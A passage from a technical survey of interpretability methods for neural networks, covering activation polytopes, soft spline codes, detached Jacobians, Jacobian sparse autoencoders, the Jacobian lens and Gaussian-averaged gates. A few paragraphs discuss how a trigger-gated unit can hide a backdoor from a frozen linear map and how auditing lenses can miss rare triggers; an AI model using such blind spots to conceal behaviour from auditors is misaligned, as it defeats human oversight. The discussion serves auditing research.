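If gates help to separate features, there should be more boundaries between activations from different classes of image than between activations from the same class. But activations from different classes also tend to be further apart, and a longer line crosses more boundaries. So Black and colleagues calculated a density by dividing the Hamming distance between two codes by the distance between the activations. For example, if two activation vectors differ in 600 gates and are 30 units apart, the density is 20.

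In the trained InceptionV1, the density was lower within classes than between them. The difference was small but highly significant (t = −14.7, where values beyond about ±2 are unlikely to be due to chance). A small difference can produce a t-value this large if there are enough pairs of images. The difference was larger in later layers, which makes sense because two pictures of dogs may have few lines and curves in common but will both contain fur and a dog's face.

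In an untrained network, the density within classes was not lower. This partly answers some readers' objection that every ReLU network has polytopes, even one with random weights, so their existence doesn't show that they are a useful unit. Training evidently arranges the boundaries to reflect the classes. But the densities are too similar to show where one feature ends and another begins.

### Scaling an activation

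Black and colleagues also predicted that making an activation vector longer or shorter would tend to change the network's output class where boundaries are dense. Dense boundaries would then have marked the range of lengths within which a direction keeps its meaning.

The results supported this only in part. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the original activation and zero. This peak appeared even for directions made of random noise, but not in untrained networks. As activations were made longer, they crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, yet the class still changed often. The researchers concluded that boundaries seem to mark only the lower end of the range.

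Simple algebra explains part of this. If we multiply an activation vector x by s, the pre-activation of a unit in the next layer is s(wᵢ·x) + bᵢ. As s grows from zero, the pre-activation changes sign at most once, at s = −bᵢ/(wᵢ·x). Units with small biases mostly switch when s is close to zero, and units without biases never switch. A large activation can therefore be scaled up a long way without leaving its region. The predicted class can still change within that region, because the class scores are affine functions of s there and one can overtake another without any gate switching.

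Scale is probably less important in transformers. Normalization rescales the residual stream before each MLP, so doubling the whole stream barely changes what the MLP receives. Readers of the paper pointed out that this should push transformers toward meaningful directions rather than meaningful polytopes. The team found this reasonable but replied that a network can have both, and that each MLP is still nonlinear. A gate can still switch when one feature becomes stronger relative to the others.

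### Regions or directions

In the same discussion, the team wrote that polytopes are relevant only for what a perfectly linear model can't explain. One reader objected that describing a network in terms of directions doesn't mean treating it as linear. On this view, the interesting objects are the directions before and after a nonlinearity, which turns one set into the other. The unit ReLU(a + b − 1), for example, takes a direction for each of two features and produces a direction for their combination, which a linear layer could not do. To explain the unit, we need only the three directions and the rule that connects them, not the regions.

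Black and colleagues argue that even if we knew every feature direction, each combination of features would interfere in its own way. For most combinations, it would be hard to predict which gates open without calculating that interference. They describe this as a problem for anyone who wants to understand a network without running it. Clustering doesn't solve the problem, because it relies on observing which gates open instead of predicting them.

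Clustering also handles combinations of features badly. A feature dictionary can describe a photo of a duck on a sunny day as "duck" plus "sunny", but a clustering algorithm assigns it to a single group. Twenty features that can each be present or absent have 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations, and a separate group for each would be far harder to use than a list of 20 directions. Black and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest splitting the spline codes themselves into parts that can be added together. This would work best if the parts involved different units, but the team did not expect them to.

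They also left open whether regions are worth the extra complexity, writing that "we're not sure".

### Soft codes for smooth activations

GELU and Swish have no sharp boundaries, so it is not obvious what a polytope would be in most language models. Black and colleagues rely on an extension by Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, which starts from the fact that a ReLU unit chooses the larger of two affine functions:

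ReLU(z) = max(0, z), where z = w·x + b

A function that takes the largest of several affine functions is called a max-affine spline. A spline code records which function each unit chose. Balestriero and Baraniuk replace this choice with probabilities, calculated as if the inputs came from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, one for each option. For a ReLU unit, the probability of choosing z over 0 is

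p = eᶻ / (e⁰ + eᶻ) = σ(z)

Averaging the two functions with these probabilities gives p·z + (1 − p)·0 = z·σ(z), which is Swish with β = 1. At z = 2, p is 0.88.

They also vary how decisive the choice is with a parameter λ between 0 and 1 (their β), so that p = σ(λz/(1 − λ)). Setting λ = 0.5 gives the case above. As λ approaches 1, the unit becomes a ReLU, and as λ approaches 0, p approaches one half for every input and the unit becomes linear. GELU's gate, Φ(z), is similar, but this formula doesn't produce it exactly.

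The soft code of an input is the list of these probabilities. Unlike an ordinary code, it shows how far the input is from each boundary. But a single map no longer applies to a whole region, so the groups depend on how similar we require the codes to be. One reader suggested ignoring boundaries and measuring how much the network's rate of change differs between two inputs, which works for any activation function.

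SwiGLU layers create a further difficulty because they don't have a fixed affine map even where no gate opens or closes. If we replace Swish with ReLU, a unit with an open gate still computes the product (w_gate·x)(w_in·x), which is quadratic in x.

Researchers often treat GELU units as simply on or off. Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, tested how much information this loses in GPT-2 small. On-off values were as good as continuous ones at predicting whether a token needs nonlinear processing (79.2% accuracy against 78.8%), but worse at predicting how large the correction should be, explaining 22% of the variation instead of 36%.

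Balogh also found that a few gates can indicate a lot about a layer's behaviour. In the last layer, seven units are on for most tokens. When all seven are on, an eighth unit is active on 0.5% of tokens and the MLP contributes little; removing it raised perplexity by 10.1%. When all seven are off, the eighth is active on 94.7% of tokens and the MLP's output is 2.8 times as large; removing it raised perplexity by 43.3%. This pattern is absent in an untrained model.

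Balogh's finding suggests that we could group codes by a few important gates instead of comparing all 3,072. But Balogh identified the eight units by comparing activity on 500,000 tokens of text, and found no such arrangement in the middle layers. The pattern also shows more about when the MLP matters than about what it computes.

### Region geometry in later language-model research

Even a very small language model produces too many activation patterns to interpret one by one. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained a two-layer ReLU transformer with about 104,000 parameters on sequences of brackets. In 220,738 samples, the first MLP produced 67,313 different patterns and the second produced 145,834. Each pattern in the second MLP occurred about 1.5 times on average, so any practical description has to group them.

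Some later researchers grouped activations by their effect on the output. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, recorded a model's activations after its first layer on two prompts, then gradually changed one set of activations into the other and measured how the output changed. For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" instead of "very", the output barely changed at first, jumped near the middle, and then barely changed again. They call the flat parts stable regions. Randomly initialized models did not have them, and the jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models. The results were similar in several model families, but not in Gemma.

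In Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of the last layer's 4,864 gates typically changed sign between two prompts, while the output suggested only one boundary between stable regions. This supports the idea that large groups of polytopes behave alike. It also suggests that most gate boundaries matter little individually, so counting them is a poor way to find the important ones.

Janiak and colleagues think that stable regions reflect meaning, but after one layer the regions may reflect the current token more than the meaning of the text. When the researchers compared many pairs of prompts, the pairs with the smoothest transitions shared their last token, even if the rest of the text was unrelated, and the pairs with the sharpest jumps ended in different tokens.

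In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) address the problem of combinations by describing each activation with a region and a position within it. They fitted up to 32,000 bell-shaped regions to 100 million activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Each region has a centre and ten directions along which activations vary. For example, one region of Llama covers several movie genres, and its directions separate them. Broader concepts, such as emotions, span several neighbouring regions.

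Moving activations towards the centre of one of these regions also steered the models better than using sparse autoencoder features did in most settings. But Shafran and colleagues derive the regions from where activations lie, without using the gates or the weights. The regions are good evidence that location in activation space carries meaning, but they do not explain how the MLPs compute with it.

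Training may also keep ordinary inputs away from gate boundaries. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) studies massive activations, a few values in the residual stream that are far larger than the rest. Suppose such a value is 1,000, a unit gives it a weight of 0.5, and everything else contributes at most 50 in either direction. The pre-activation is then between 450 and 550, so the gate stays open whatever the other features are.

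To test this, they counted how many gates change sign within a small neighbourhood of an input. In a small GPT trained on Shakespeare, setting the four largest activations to zero raised the count from 11.65 to 43.09, while zeroing four random ones barely changed it (11.62). Zeroing the largest activations also reduced the model's accuracy from 63% to 26%, so it disrupted much more than the gates. In the language model Pythia 160M, zeroing the six largest activations raised the count from about 2,483 to 3,256.

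If a massive activation controlled every gate in a layer, we could read the gates from the weights once we knew its position and sign. The layer would then act as a single linear map on all ordinary inputs. But the counts in Pythia show that many gates still change close to ordinary inputs. Fahradyan and colleagues measured this only around sampled inputs, and their theory leaves out attention and normalization.

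Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, come closest to reading meaningful regions from weights. Every possible next token has a region of final activations for which it gets the highest score. If token j has unembedding vector Uⱼ and bias bⱼ, its score for a final activation z is Uⱼ·z + bⱼ. The token with the highest score is also the one with the lowest value of

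|z − Uⱼ/2|² − (bⱼ + |Uⱼ|²/4)

because expanding the square leaves |z|², which is the same for all tokens, minus the score. Each region therefore has a centre, Uⱼ/2, and a second number that makes it larger or smaller, and both come directly from the weights. From these, Ma and Wolfinger tried to work out which concepts include others, as "dog" includes particular breeds. For animals in the model Phi-2 they were right in 73% of cases, against 51% for a random baseline, but for one category in Pythia-70M they did worse than the baseline.

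This works without data because no gates lie between the final activations and the scores. For earlier layers, Ma and Wolfinger label the region around a hidden vector by running the vector through the rest of the network with attention to other tokens switched off. They replace smooth activation functions with piecewise-linear approximations, which they require to be accurate only on a given dataset.

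## Local linearization: exact at one input

Networks with GELU or Swish units have no regions of input space where one linear map is exact, but for any single input we can calculate a linear map that reproduces the network's output. This works even for language models with billions of parameters, including their attention and normalization layers. We have to run the model on the input first, though, and the map can be badly wrong for any other input.

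### The Jacobian

The Jacobian of a network at an input x is a matrix J(x) of rates of change. The entry in row i and column j is ∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ, the rate at which output i changes when we increase input j and leave the other inputs alone. For a small change δ to the input,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)δ

In a ReLU network, a small enough change to the input x leaves every gate unchanged, unless x lies exactly on a boundary between activation regions. The Jacobian is therefore the matrix of the effective map, which is A(x) = W₂D(x)W₁ for one hidden layer. This matrix is constant within an activation region, so the approximation above is exact as long as x + δ stays in the region. In the example by Stargalla and colleagues, the output is −x wherever x > 0 and y > x, so the Jacobian is (−1, 0) throughout that area.

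In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the Jacobian by the input gives the exact output, J(x)x = f(x). The same matrix therefore maps the input to its output and describes how that output would respond to a small change in the input.

### Gate values and slopes

With a smooth activation function φ, these two tasks require different matrices. A unit's gate value is φ(z)/z, the factor by which it multiplies its pre-activation z. Its slope is φ′(z), the rate at which its activation changes with z. For ReLU, both are 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. For GELU, the gate value is Φ(z) and the slope is Φ(z) + z·n(z), where Φ and n are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution.

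| z | GELU(z) | Gate value | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.046 | 0.023 | −0.085 |
| −1 | −0.159 | 0.159 | −0.083 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 1.083 |
| 2 | 1.954 | 0.977 | 1.085 |

The gate value is always positive, but the slope is negative whenever z is below about −0.75. Suppose a feature feeds a unit with a weight of 1, the unit's outgoing weight is also 1, and z is −1. The feature's connection to the output is then 0.159 if calculated from the gate value, but −0.083 if calculated from the slope.

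If we increase the feature by 0.1, the activation falls from −0.159 to −0.166, so the slope gives the correct direction of change. But the unit's output of −0.159 is the gate value times the pre-activation, and multiplying the slope by the pre-activation gives +0.083 instead. Putting gate values on the diagonal of D(x) therefore gives a map that reproduces the output, but getting the Jacobian requires putting slopes there instead.

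### Golden's detached Jacobian

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, built output-reproducing maps for whole language models. The method extends the thought experiment of Elhage and colleagues, who froze attention patterns in models without MLPs. It relies on each operation having the form A(x)·x, where A(x) is a matrix that depends on the input x, as is the case in many transformers. Golden runs the model on a prompt and freezes every A(x) at its value for that prompt by "detaching" it, so that the software treats it as a constant when calculating the Jacobian. Detaching doesn't change the model's output.

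Golden freezes one thing in each kind of nonlinear layer:

- Normalization divides x by a measure of its overall size. Golden freezes the divisor and lets x vary.
- A SwiGLU layer multiplies Swish(Wx) by Zx. Golden freezes the whole of Swish(Wx) and lets Zx vary. For a plain Swish or GELU unit, Golden freezes only the gate value.
- An attention head multiplies its attention pattern by the vectors it moves. Golden freezes the pattern and lets the vectors vary.

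The ordinary Jacobian can't replace this one in a normalization layer. Scaling the layer's input x doesn't change its output, so multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by x gives zero. If we freeze the divisor before computing the Jacobian, multiplying it by x gives the layer's actual output.

For a prompt with token embeddings x₀, …, x_k, the result is one matrix per token:

y = J₀⁺x₀ + J₁⁺x₁ + … + J_k⁺x_k

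Here y is the vector that the model's unembedding matrix turns into scores for the next token. Golden tested this on Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Mistral's Ministral and OLMo 2. The largest model was a compressed Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The relative error was about 10⁻⁶ with 32-bit numbers and about 10⁻³ with 16-bit numbers. In a later version of the paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), Golden used 64-bit numbers and got errors below 10⁻¹³ for models of up to 14 billion parameters. The error shrinks as the precision grows, so it is evidently just rounding. The ordinary Jacobian gave outputs far from the correct one.

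In Llama 3.2 3B, each token's matrix is 3,072 by 3,072, so the exact map for an eight-token prompt contains about 75 million numbers. To make the map readable, Golden used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of parts ordered by strength. Each part responds to one input direction and produces one output direction.

On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B most often continues with "most". The strongest output directions correspond to tokens such as "most" and "first". The input directions correspond to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with tokens with no clear relation to the prompt. Qwen 3 14B continues with "only". Its directions for early layers are unintelligible, but by layer 25 they correspond to bridges, highways and exits.

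A few parts dominate each matrix. Golden measured this with the stable rank, the sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength. Strengths of 10, 1 and 1, for example, give a stable rank of 102/100 = 1.02. Across 100 short phrases, the first token's matrix had an average stable rank of 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B.

A map can be exact and low-rank without describing a mechanism. For any network, the matrix yxᵀ/|x|² turns the input x into the output y exactly, and it has rank one. The detached Jacobian is more informative than this matrix because Golden derives it from the model's weights, layer by layer. To show that it describes a mechanism, it would still have to be used to predict something other than the output it was calculated from.

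Golden used the map for "The Golden Gate" to steer models on other prompts. With the map mixed into a middle layer, Qwen 3 8B continued "Here is a painting of the" with a description of the Golden Gate Bridge. These are pilot results, with one example for each of three models. Adding a fixed "bridge" vector might work just as well, because a matrix with one dominant output direction pushes almost any input in that direction.

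Golden says the map is accurate only at the input where it was computed. At nearby inputs, the detached Jacobian is "extremely different" because the function curves strongly. Golden calls such models pointwise linear, as opposed to piecewise linear like ReLU networks. Golden also argues that the neighbourhood matters less for language models, since their inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens. That is reasonable, but changing a single token also changes the map, so we have to run the model again. *TensorLens* (2026) expresses an entire transformer as an input-dependent linear operator, which also has to be recomputed for each input.

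### Freezing is a choice

Golden's map is not the only exact one. Consider a unit that outputs the product a·b, and suppose that a is 2 and b is 3. We can make the unit linear by freezing either factor:

| Method | Weights on a and b | Weights times inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze a at 2 | 0 and 2 | 6 |
| Freeze b at 3 | 3 and 0 | 6 |
| Average of these two maps | 1.5 and 1 | 6 |
| Ordinary gradient | 3 and 2 | 12 |

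The first three maps all reproduce the output of 6, but they disagree about where it comes from. In the first, everything comes from b, and in the second, everything comes from a. (Keeping both factors, as one can in a bilinear layer, avoids the choice.)

The maps also give different predictions. If a rises to 3, the true output is 9. The map with b frozen gives 9, the map with a frozen still gives 6, and the average gives 7.5. If b rises to 4 instead, the true output is 8, and only the map with a frozen gives 8.

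The gradient overshoots because doubling both factors quadruples their product. *RelP* (2025) calls this "spurious doubling" and halves the gradient at each product to remove it. But the 12 is also the sum of two correct effects, since setting either a or b to zero lowers the output by 6. No way of splitting the 6 between a and b can match both effects, because each factor is necessary for the whole output.

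Each unit in a SwiGLU layer is such a product, and we can freeze either factor, so a layer with m units has up to 2ᵐ exact maps, not counting averages. Published methods differ in what they freeze. Golden freezes all of Swish(Wx). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a version of RelP that freezes only the sigmoid inside Swish and halves the gradient through the product.

Suppose a unit's gate vector gives w_gate·x = 2 and its input vector gives w_in·x = 3. The activation function turns the 2 into 1.76, so the output is 1.76 × 3 = 5.28. Golden's map assigns all 5.28 to the input vector, while the half rule assigns 2.64 to each vector.

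Researchers have the same disagreement about attention in layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that divide a network's output score among its inputs by working backwards through the layers. Some versions hold the attention pattern constant. Others, such as AttnLRP, give half of the score to the pattern and pass it on to the queries and keys that produced it, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains. The paper adds that AttnLRP outperformed an earlier LRP method and several other methods in a comparison by its developers. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) contrasts the two treatments in relation to leave-one-out tests, which remove one input at a time and measure how much the output changes.

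Tests like these can show which choice is more useful for a purpose. The output itself can't, because every choice reproduces it.

### What a frozen map leaves out

If we take the gates and attention patterns as given, a frozen map fully accounts for how much each token contributed to one prediction. This is useful for finding which words a particular answer drew on. But like every effective map, it leaves out how the model set those gates and patterns.

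A SwiGLU unit might have a gate vector that responds only to a trigger word and an input vector that responds only to some ordinary feature b. When the trigger is present, the gate opens and the unit passes b on. In Golden's map for this prompt, the unit's output comes entirely from b, and the trigger has a weight of zero. But without the trigger the output would be zero, so an auditor who looked only at this map would miss that the output depends on the trigger.

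Similarly, for an induction head, the frozen map shows that the head copied a certain token, but not that it attended to that token because the one before it matched the current token. Ameisen and colleagues' attributions between transcoder features also hold attention patterns fixed, so they don't show why a head attended to a particular token either.

The ordinary Jacobian also differentiates the frozen parts, which recovers some of this information. For a·b at (2, 3), the gradient shows that both factors matter. But when a gate is firmly open or closed, its derivative is close to zero, so the Jacobian doesn't show which part of the input put it in that state. To identify that part, we have to make a large change to the input or read the gate's condition from the weights.

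### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried to make Jacobians readable by choosing better features. They trained two sparse autoencoders together, one on an MLP's inputs and one on its outputs. They penalized both reconstruction errors and the sum of the absolute values of the Jacobian of the function from active input features to output features. Training therefore favours sets of features in which each output feature depends on only a few input features.

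A full Jacobian between 32,000 input features and 32,000 output features has about a billion entries for every token. Farnik and colleagues allow only 32 features of each kind to be active at a time, so they need to calculate only 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries. With this reduction, training a pair of these autoencoders took about twice as long as training one ordinary autoencoder.

They trained on 300 million tokens, using Pythia language models with up to 410 million parameters. The Jacobians had far fewer large entries than with ordinary autoencoders, while reconstruction was slightly worse and the features were about as easy to interpret. The Jacobians were also much sparser in trained models than in models with randomized weights, which suggests the method picks up structure the models learned.

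A near-zero entry in a Jacobian rules out an effect only for small changes. To test larger changes, Farnik and colleagues subtracted 1 from the activation of an input feature (the median activation was 2.5). In 97.7% of 10 million pairs of features, the Jacobian entry almost exactly predicted the size of the change in the output feature. Most of the relationships between single features were linear.

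This is encouraging because it means gates rarely interfere when one feature changes. But the test changed only one feature at a time, and the product a·b would pass it perfectly. When b is 3, the output is a straight line in a with a slope of 3, and when b is 5, the slope is 5. So each Jacobian can be accurate over a wide range and still differ from one text to the next. To get a general rule, we would also need to know how the Jacobian's entries depend on the other features.

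The method covers one MLP at a time. Farnik and colleagues implemented it for GPT-2-style MLPs, which have no separate gates, though they expect it to be fairly easy to extend to gated layers. They found that the pairs of features with the largest Jacobian entries were generally interpretable, but they thought that interpreting them properly was a subtle problem and left it for later work.

### Averaging Jacobians over many inputs

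A simpler way to get a general statement is to average the Jacobians of many inputs into one fixed matrix. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) did this for individual relations, such as the one between musicians and their instruments. It averaged the Jacobian and a bias term over several examples of a relation to get an affine map, which can take the model's representation of Miles Davis to "trumpet". Averaging only makes sense if the model applies nearly the same linear map to all musicians. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that for relations between word forms, the average Jacobian works nearly as well without the bias term. The paper tested only GPT-J and Llama-7b, and did not check whether the models rely on such maps.

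Anthropic published the Jacobian lens in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues). The method calculates how the residual stream at a given layer affects the final layer, at the same position and all later ones. Averaging this over positions and over 1,000 varied text sequences of 128 tokens each gives one matrix per layer. Multiplying an activation by its layer's matrix and then by the unembedding matrix produces a ranked list of tokens that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

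Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians over many prompts because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes an activation's general tendency with its particular use in that prompt. They say this trades exactness on any one prompt for a map that doesn't depend on context. The loss of exactness is large. Through most of the network, their lens predicts the model's actual next token worse than the logit lens, a simpler method that applies the unembedding matrix directly to an activation.

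The lens is better at showing intermediate steps. On one prompt whose answer was "red", successive layers showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". On six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, it showed them more reliably than the logit lens and a trained alternative, and it needed only about 10 sequences to beat both. Holding attention patterns fixed made little difference to the readings, so the choice of what to freeze seems to matter less after averaging.

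Two groups have since worked out what the average Jacobian means. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) starts from a known theorem that a function's average Jacobian equals the slope of its best linear fit if the inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. For other distributions, the two can differ. For example, suppose the input z to the unit ReLU(z − 1) is −2 half of the time and 2 otherwise. The unit's slope is 0 at −2 and 1 at 2, which averages to 0.5. But its output rises only from 0 to 1 as z goes from −2 to 2, so the best straight line has a slope of 0.25. If z followed a standard normal distribution, both numbers would be 0.159.

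Even the best linear map has an error of its own, because the function is nonlinear. Yan and colleagues measured both kinds of error in Qwen3-8B and found that they shrink towards the final layers. They think this explains why the lens fails in early layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the lens's readings in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth.

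Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that transformer activations are far from Gaussian, partly because of massive activations. They also show that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians it averages, and they found such differences in four open language models. In the absolute-value network, for example, the slope is −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive inputs, so it averages to 0 over equal numbers of each.

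Ostrow and colleagues describe exactly what remains after averaging. For an input direction v, the strength of the averaged response is the product of three numbers:

|J̄v| = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The first, a(v), is the average size of the response. The other two lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistent the response is across later positions in the text (ρ_τ) and across contexts (ρ_c). If a direction raises a score in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, ρ_c is 0 and the direction disappears from the average, however strong its effects are. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a text that begins with the statement that today is opposite day, which would change how a model should treat everything that follows.

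So averaging removes much of what makes gated networks hard to read, leaving the effects that gates and attention patterns disturb least. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) therefore uses an averaged Jacobian to focus sparse autoencoders on the directions that most affect later layers. It too calculates the average from sampled prompts. The next section covers averages that can be calculated from the weights and an assumed distribution of inputs.

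The lens has shown some promise for auditing: in a model trained to write malicious code, it showed the tokens "secretly" and "trick". But Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the lens is enough to catch every harmful plan, partly because well-practised behaviour may not pass through the representations it can read. Like other methods that rely on ordinary text, the lens can also miss rare triggers. If a trigger changes how the later layers treat an activation, the lens still reads that activation as it would in ordinary text.

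## Averaging the gates over an assumed input distribution

The Jacobian lens averages slopes over sampled text, which requires running the model. For an MLP, we can get a similar average without running the model if we assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with a known centre and spread. We can then calculate from the weights how often each ReLU unit is on. Replacing the gates on the diagonal of D with these frequencies gives one fixed matrix for the whole layer.

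### Expected gates

Suppose the input x follows the distribution N(μ, Σ), where μ is the mean and the covariance matrix Σ records how much the inputs vary and how they vary together. We want the affine function Bx + c with the smallest average squared distance from the network's output f(x). If Σ is invertible, ordinary regression gives

B = Cov[f(x), x] Σ⁻¹

Normally we would estimate the first factor by running the network on samples. Stein's lemma makes this unnecessary. For a standard normal variable z, the lemma is

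E[zφ(z)] = E[φ′(z)]

The proof is a single integration by parts. The standard normal density n(z) has the derivative −z·n(z), so

∫ zφ(z)n(z)dz = −∫ φ(z)n′(z)dz = ∫ φ′(z)n(z)dz

For a hidden unit with pre-activation zᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ, the same argument gives

Cov[φ(zᵢ), x] = E[φ′(zᵢ)] Cov[zᵢ, x] = E[φ′(zᵢ)] wᵢᵀΣ

So the nonlinearity multiplies the unit's covariance with every input by the same number, its average slope. Let G be the diagonal matrix of these average slopes. Then Cov[f(x), x] = W₂GW₁Σ, and Σ cancels:

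B = W₂GW₁

The constant is c = E[f(x)] − Bμ, and for ReLU and GELU the average output E[f(x)] also has an exact formula.

ReLU's slope is always 1 or 0, so each entry of G is the probability that the corresponding unit is on. This probability is Φ(mᵢ/sᵢ), where mᵢ = wᵢ·μ + bᵢ is the mean of the pre-activation and sᵢ = √(wᵢᵀΣwᵢ) is its standard deviation. For example, a unit whose pre-activation has mean 1 and standard deviation 2 has an expected gate of Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.69.

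For GELU, the slope and the gate value differ at a single input, and so do their averages. If z is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the average gate value is 0.76 and the average slope is 0.87, which is the slope of the best linear fit.

### The absolute-value network again

For the network that computes |x|, the slope of the best linear fit is P(x > 0) − P(x < 0), which depends heavily on the assumed distribution:

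| Assumed inputs | Best linear fit | Share of the output's variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) | 0.80 | 0% |
| N(2, 1) | 0.95x + 0.11 | 98% |

Under N(2, 1), about 98% of inputs are positive, so the network nearly always copies its input and the linear fit is good. Under N(0, 1), the two slopes cancel, and the best linear fit is a constant. The expected gates are correct in both cases, but a single matrix can't represent a function with opposite slopes on two halves of the inputs.

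A quadratic can. By symmetry, the best quadratic for N(0, 1) has the form ax² + c. Regressing |x| on x² gives

a = (E|x|³ − E|x|E[x²]) / Var[x²] = (1.596 − 0.798)/2 = 0.40

and c = 0.798 − 0.40 = 0.40. The fit, 0.40x² + 0.40, explains 88% of the variance. It also conveys the main fact about the network, that the output grows with the size of the input whatever its sign. It is less accurate far from zero. At x = 10, which practically never occurs under N(0, 1), the quadratic gives about 40 instead of 10.

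### Quadratics and gated units

Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, worked out how to calculate such fits for whole layers with one set of hidden units. The calculation requires averages such as E[φ(y)x₁x₂], where y is a pre-activation and x₁ and x₂ are inputs. These are integrals over several variables, but for Gaussian inputs they reduce to integrals over one. The trick is to split each of two variables Y₁ and Y₂ into a part that a third variable X predicts and a remainder:

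Yᵢ = αᵢ + βᵢX + εᵢ

For jointly Gaussian variables, the remainders have mean zero and are independent of X. Multiplying out therefore gives

E[g(X)Y₁Y₂] = β₁β₂E[g(X)X²] + (α₁β₂ + α₂β₁)E[g(X)X] + (α₁α₂ + Cov[ε₁, ε₂])E[g(X)]

for any function g for which these averages exist. All the other terms contain a single remainder, so they average to zero.

There is also a shorter way to get the quadratic part if the inputs follow a single Gaussian. Applying Stein's lemma twice shows that the quadratic part for output k has the matrix

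½ Σᵢ cₖᵢ E[φ″(zᵢ)] wᵢwᵢᵀ

where cₖᵢ is the weight from unit i to output k. For ReLU, E[φ″(zᵢ)] is the probability density of the pre-activation at zero. The linear part of the fit thus depends on how often a unit is on, and the quadratic part on how often its pre-activation is close to the threshold. A unit that is almost always on, or almost always off, adds almost nothing to the quadratic part. In the absolute-value network, both densities are 0.40 under N(0, 1), and the formula gives ½(0.40 + 0.40) = 0.40 again.

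Belrose and Rigg's method also covers gated linear units, because their two projections of a Gaussian input are jointly Gaussian. This settles the choice of which factor to freeze. Suppose a unit outputs a·b, and a and b are independent with means of 2 and 3. The best linear fit is

3a + 2b − 6

The two slopes match the ordinary gradient at the mean, and the constant removes the double counting. If both means are zero, the best linear fit is zero everywhere, because the effect of each factor then depends entirely on the sign of the other. The best quadratic fit is a·b itself, which is exact.

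### Polynomials for a digit classifier

Belrose and Rigg tested their approximants on a ReLU network with one hidden layer that they trained on MNIST. They modelled the images as a mixture of ten Gaussians, one per digit, each with the mean and covariance of the real images of that digit. At the end of training, the best quadratic explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs.

They also fitted polynomials at many points during training. In the first few hundred steps, both the linear and the quadratic fit improved. Somewhere between steps 500 and 1,000, the linear fit began to get sharply worse, and it continued to do so until about step 4,000, while the quadratic fit hardly changed. Belrose and Rigg interpret this as a phase in which the network learns to use quadratic features. (The early improvement disappeared when they compared the networks' predicted probabilities instead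 of their raw outputs.)

The coefficients were partly readable. For the digit 3, the linear coefficients and the strongest direction in the quadratic part both looked like a 3. They were clearest between about 4,000 and 16,000 training steps, before the network started to overfit.

The network has ten outputs, so the linear coefficients identify at most ten directions in the 784-dimensional pixel space. To test whether the network relies on these directions, Belrose and Rigg removed them from every test image, strongest first. The network's accuracy fell below 50% after four were removed and was close to chance after all ten, although people could still recognize the digits. The approximants' accuracy fell along with the network's. This is good evidence that the approximants describe the network's own behaviour, because the altered images were unlike the training images.

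But the quadratic result did depend on samples. Belrose and Rigg explain in a footnote that exact quadratic fits for the mixture were intractable. With 784 pixels there are 307,720 quadratic terms, and the covariance matrix of those terms has about 95 billion entries. This matrix is diagonal for a standard Gaussian, which makes the problem easy, so they calculated the quadratic for that case and then fine-tuned it to match the network on samples from the mixture. The samples were synthetic, but they still had to run the network on them. Only the linear fits came directly from the weights and the ten means and covariances.

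MNIST is also a favourable case. Belrose and Rigg chose it partly because a Gaussian mixture imitates it so well that people have trouble telling the samples from real digits. They suggest applying the method to the MLPs of transformers, but left that for later work. If a quadratic fits badly there, a cubic is unlikely to help because it would have too many coefficients. They don't recommend going above degree two for high-dimensional inputs.

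### Averages through several layers

A second hidden layer causes a new problem because its inputs are not Gaussian, even if the network's inputs are. Stacking quadratic approximations of the layers doesn't help much, since the degree doubles with each layer and four layers give a polynomial of degree 16.

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, have studied the more modest goal of estimating a deep network's average output. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) take the weights of a particular network, assume its inputs are independent standard normals, N(0, I), and carry a summary of the distribution forward from layer to layer.

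The second-order version of their method tracks the mean and covariance of each layer:

1. Multiplying by a weight matrix W turns the mean μ into Wμ and the covariance Σ into WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
2. At the nonlinearity, the method treats the pre-activations as Gaussian and calculates each unit's new mean and variance.
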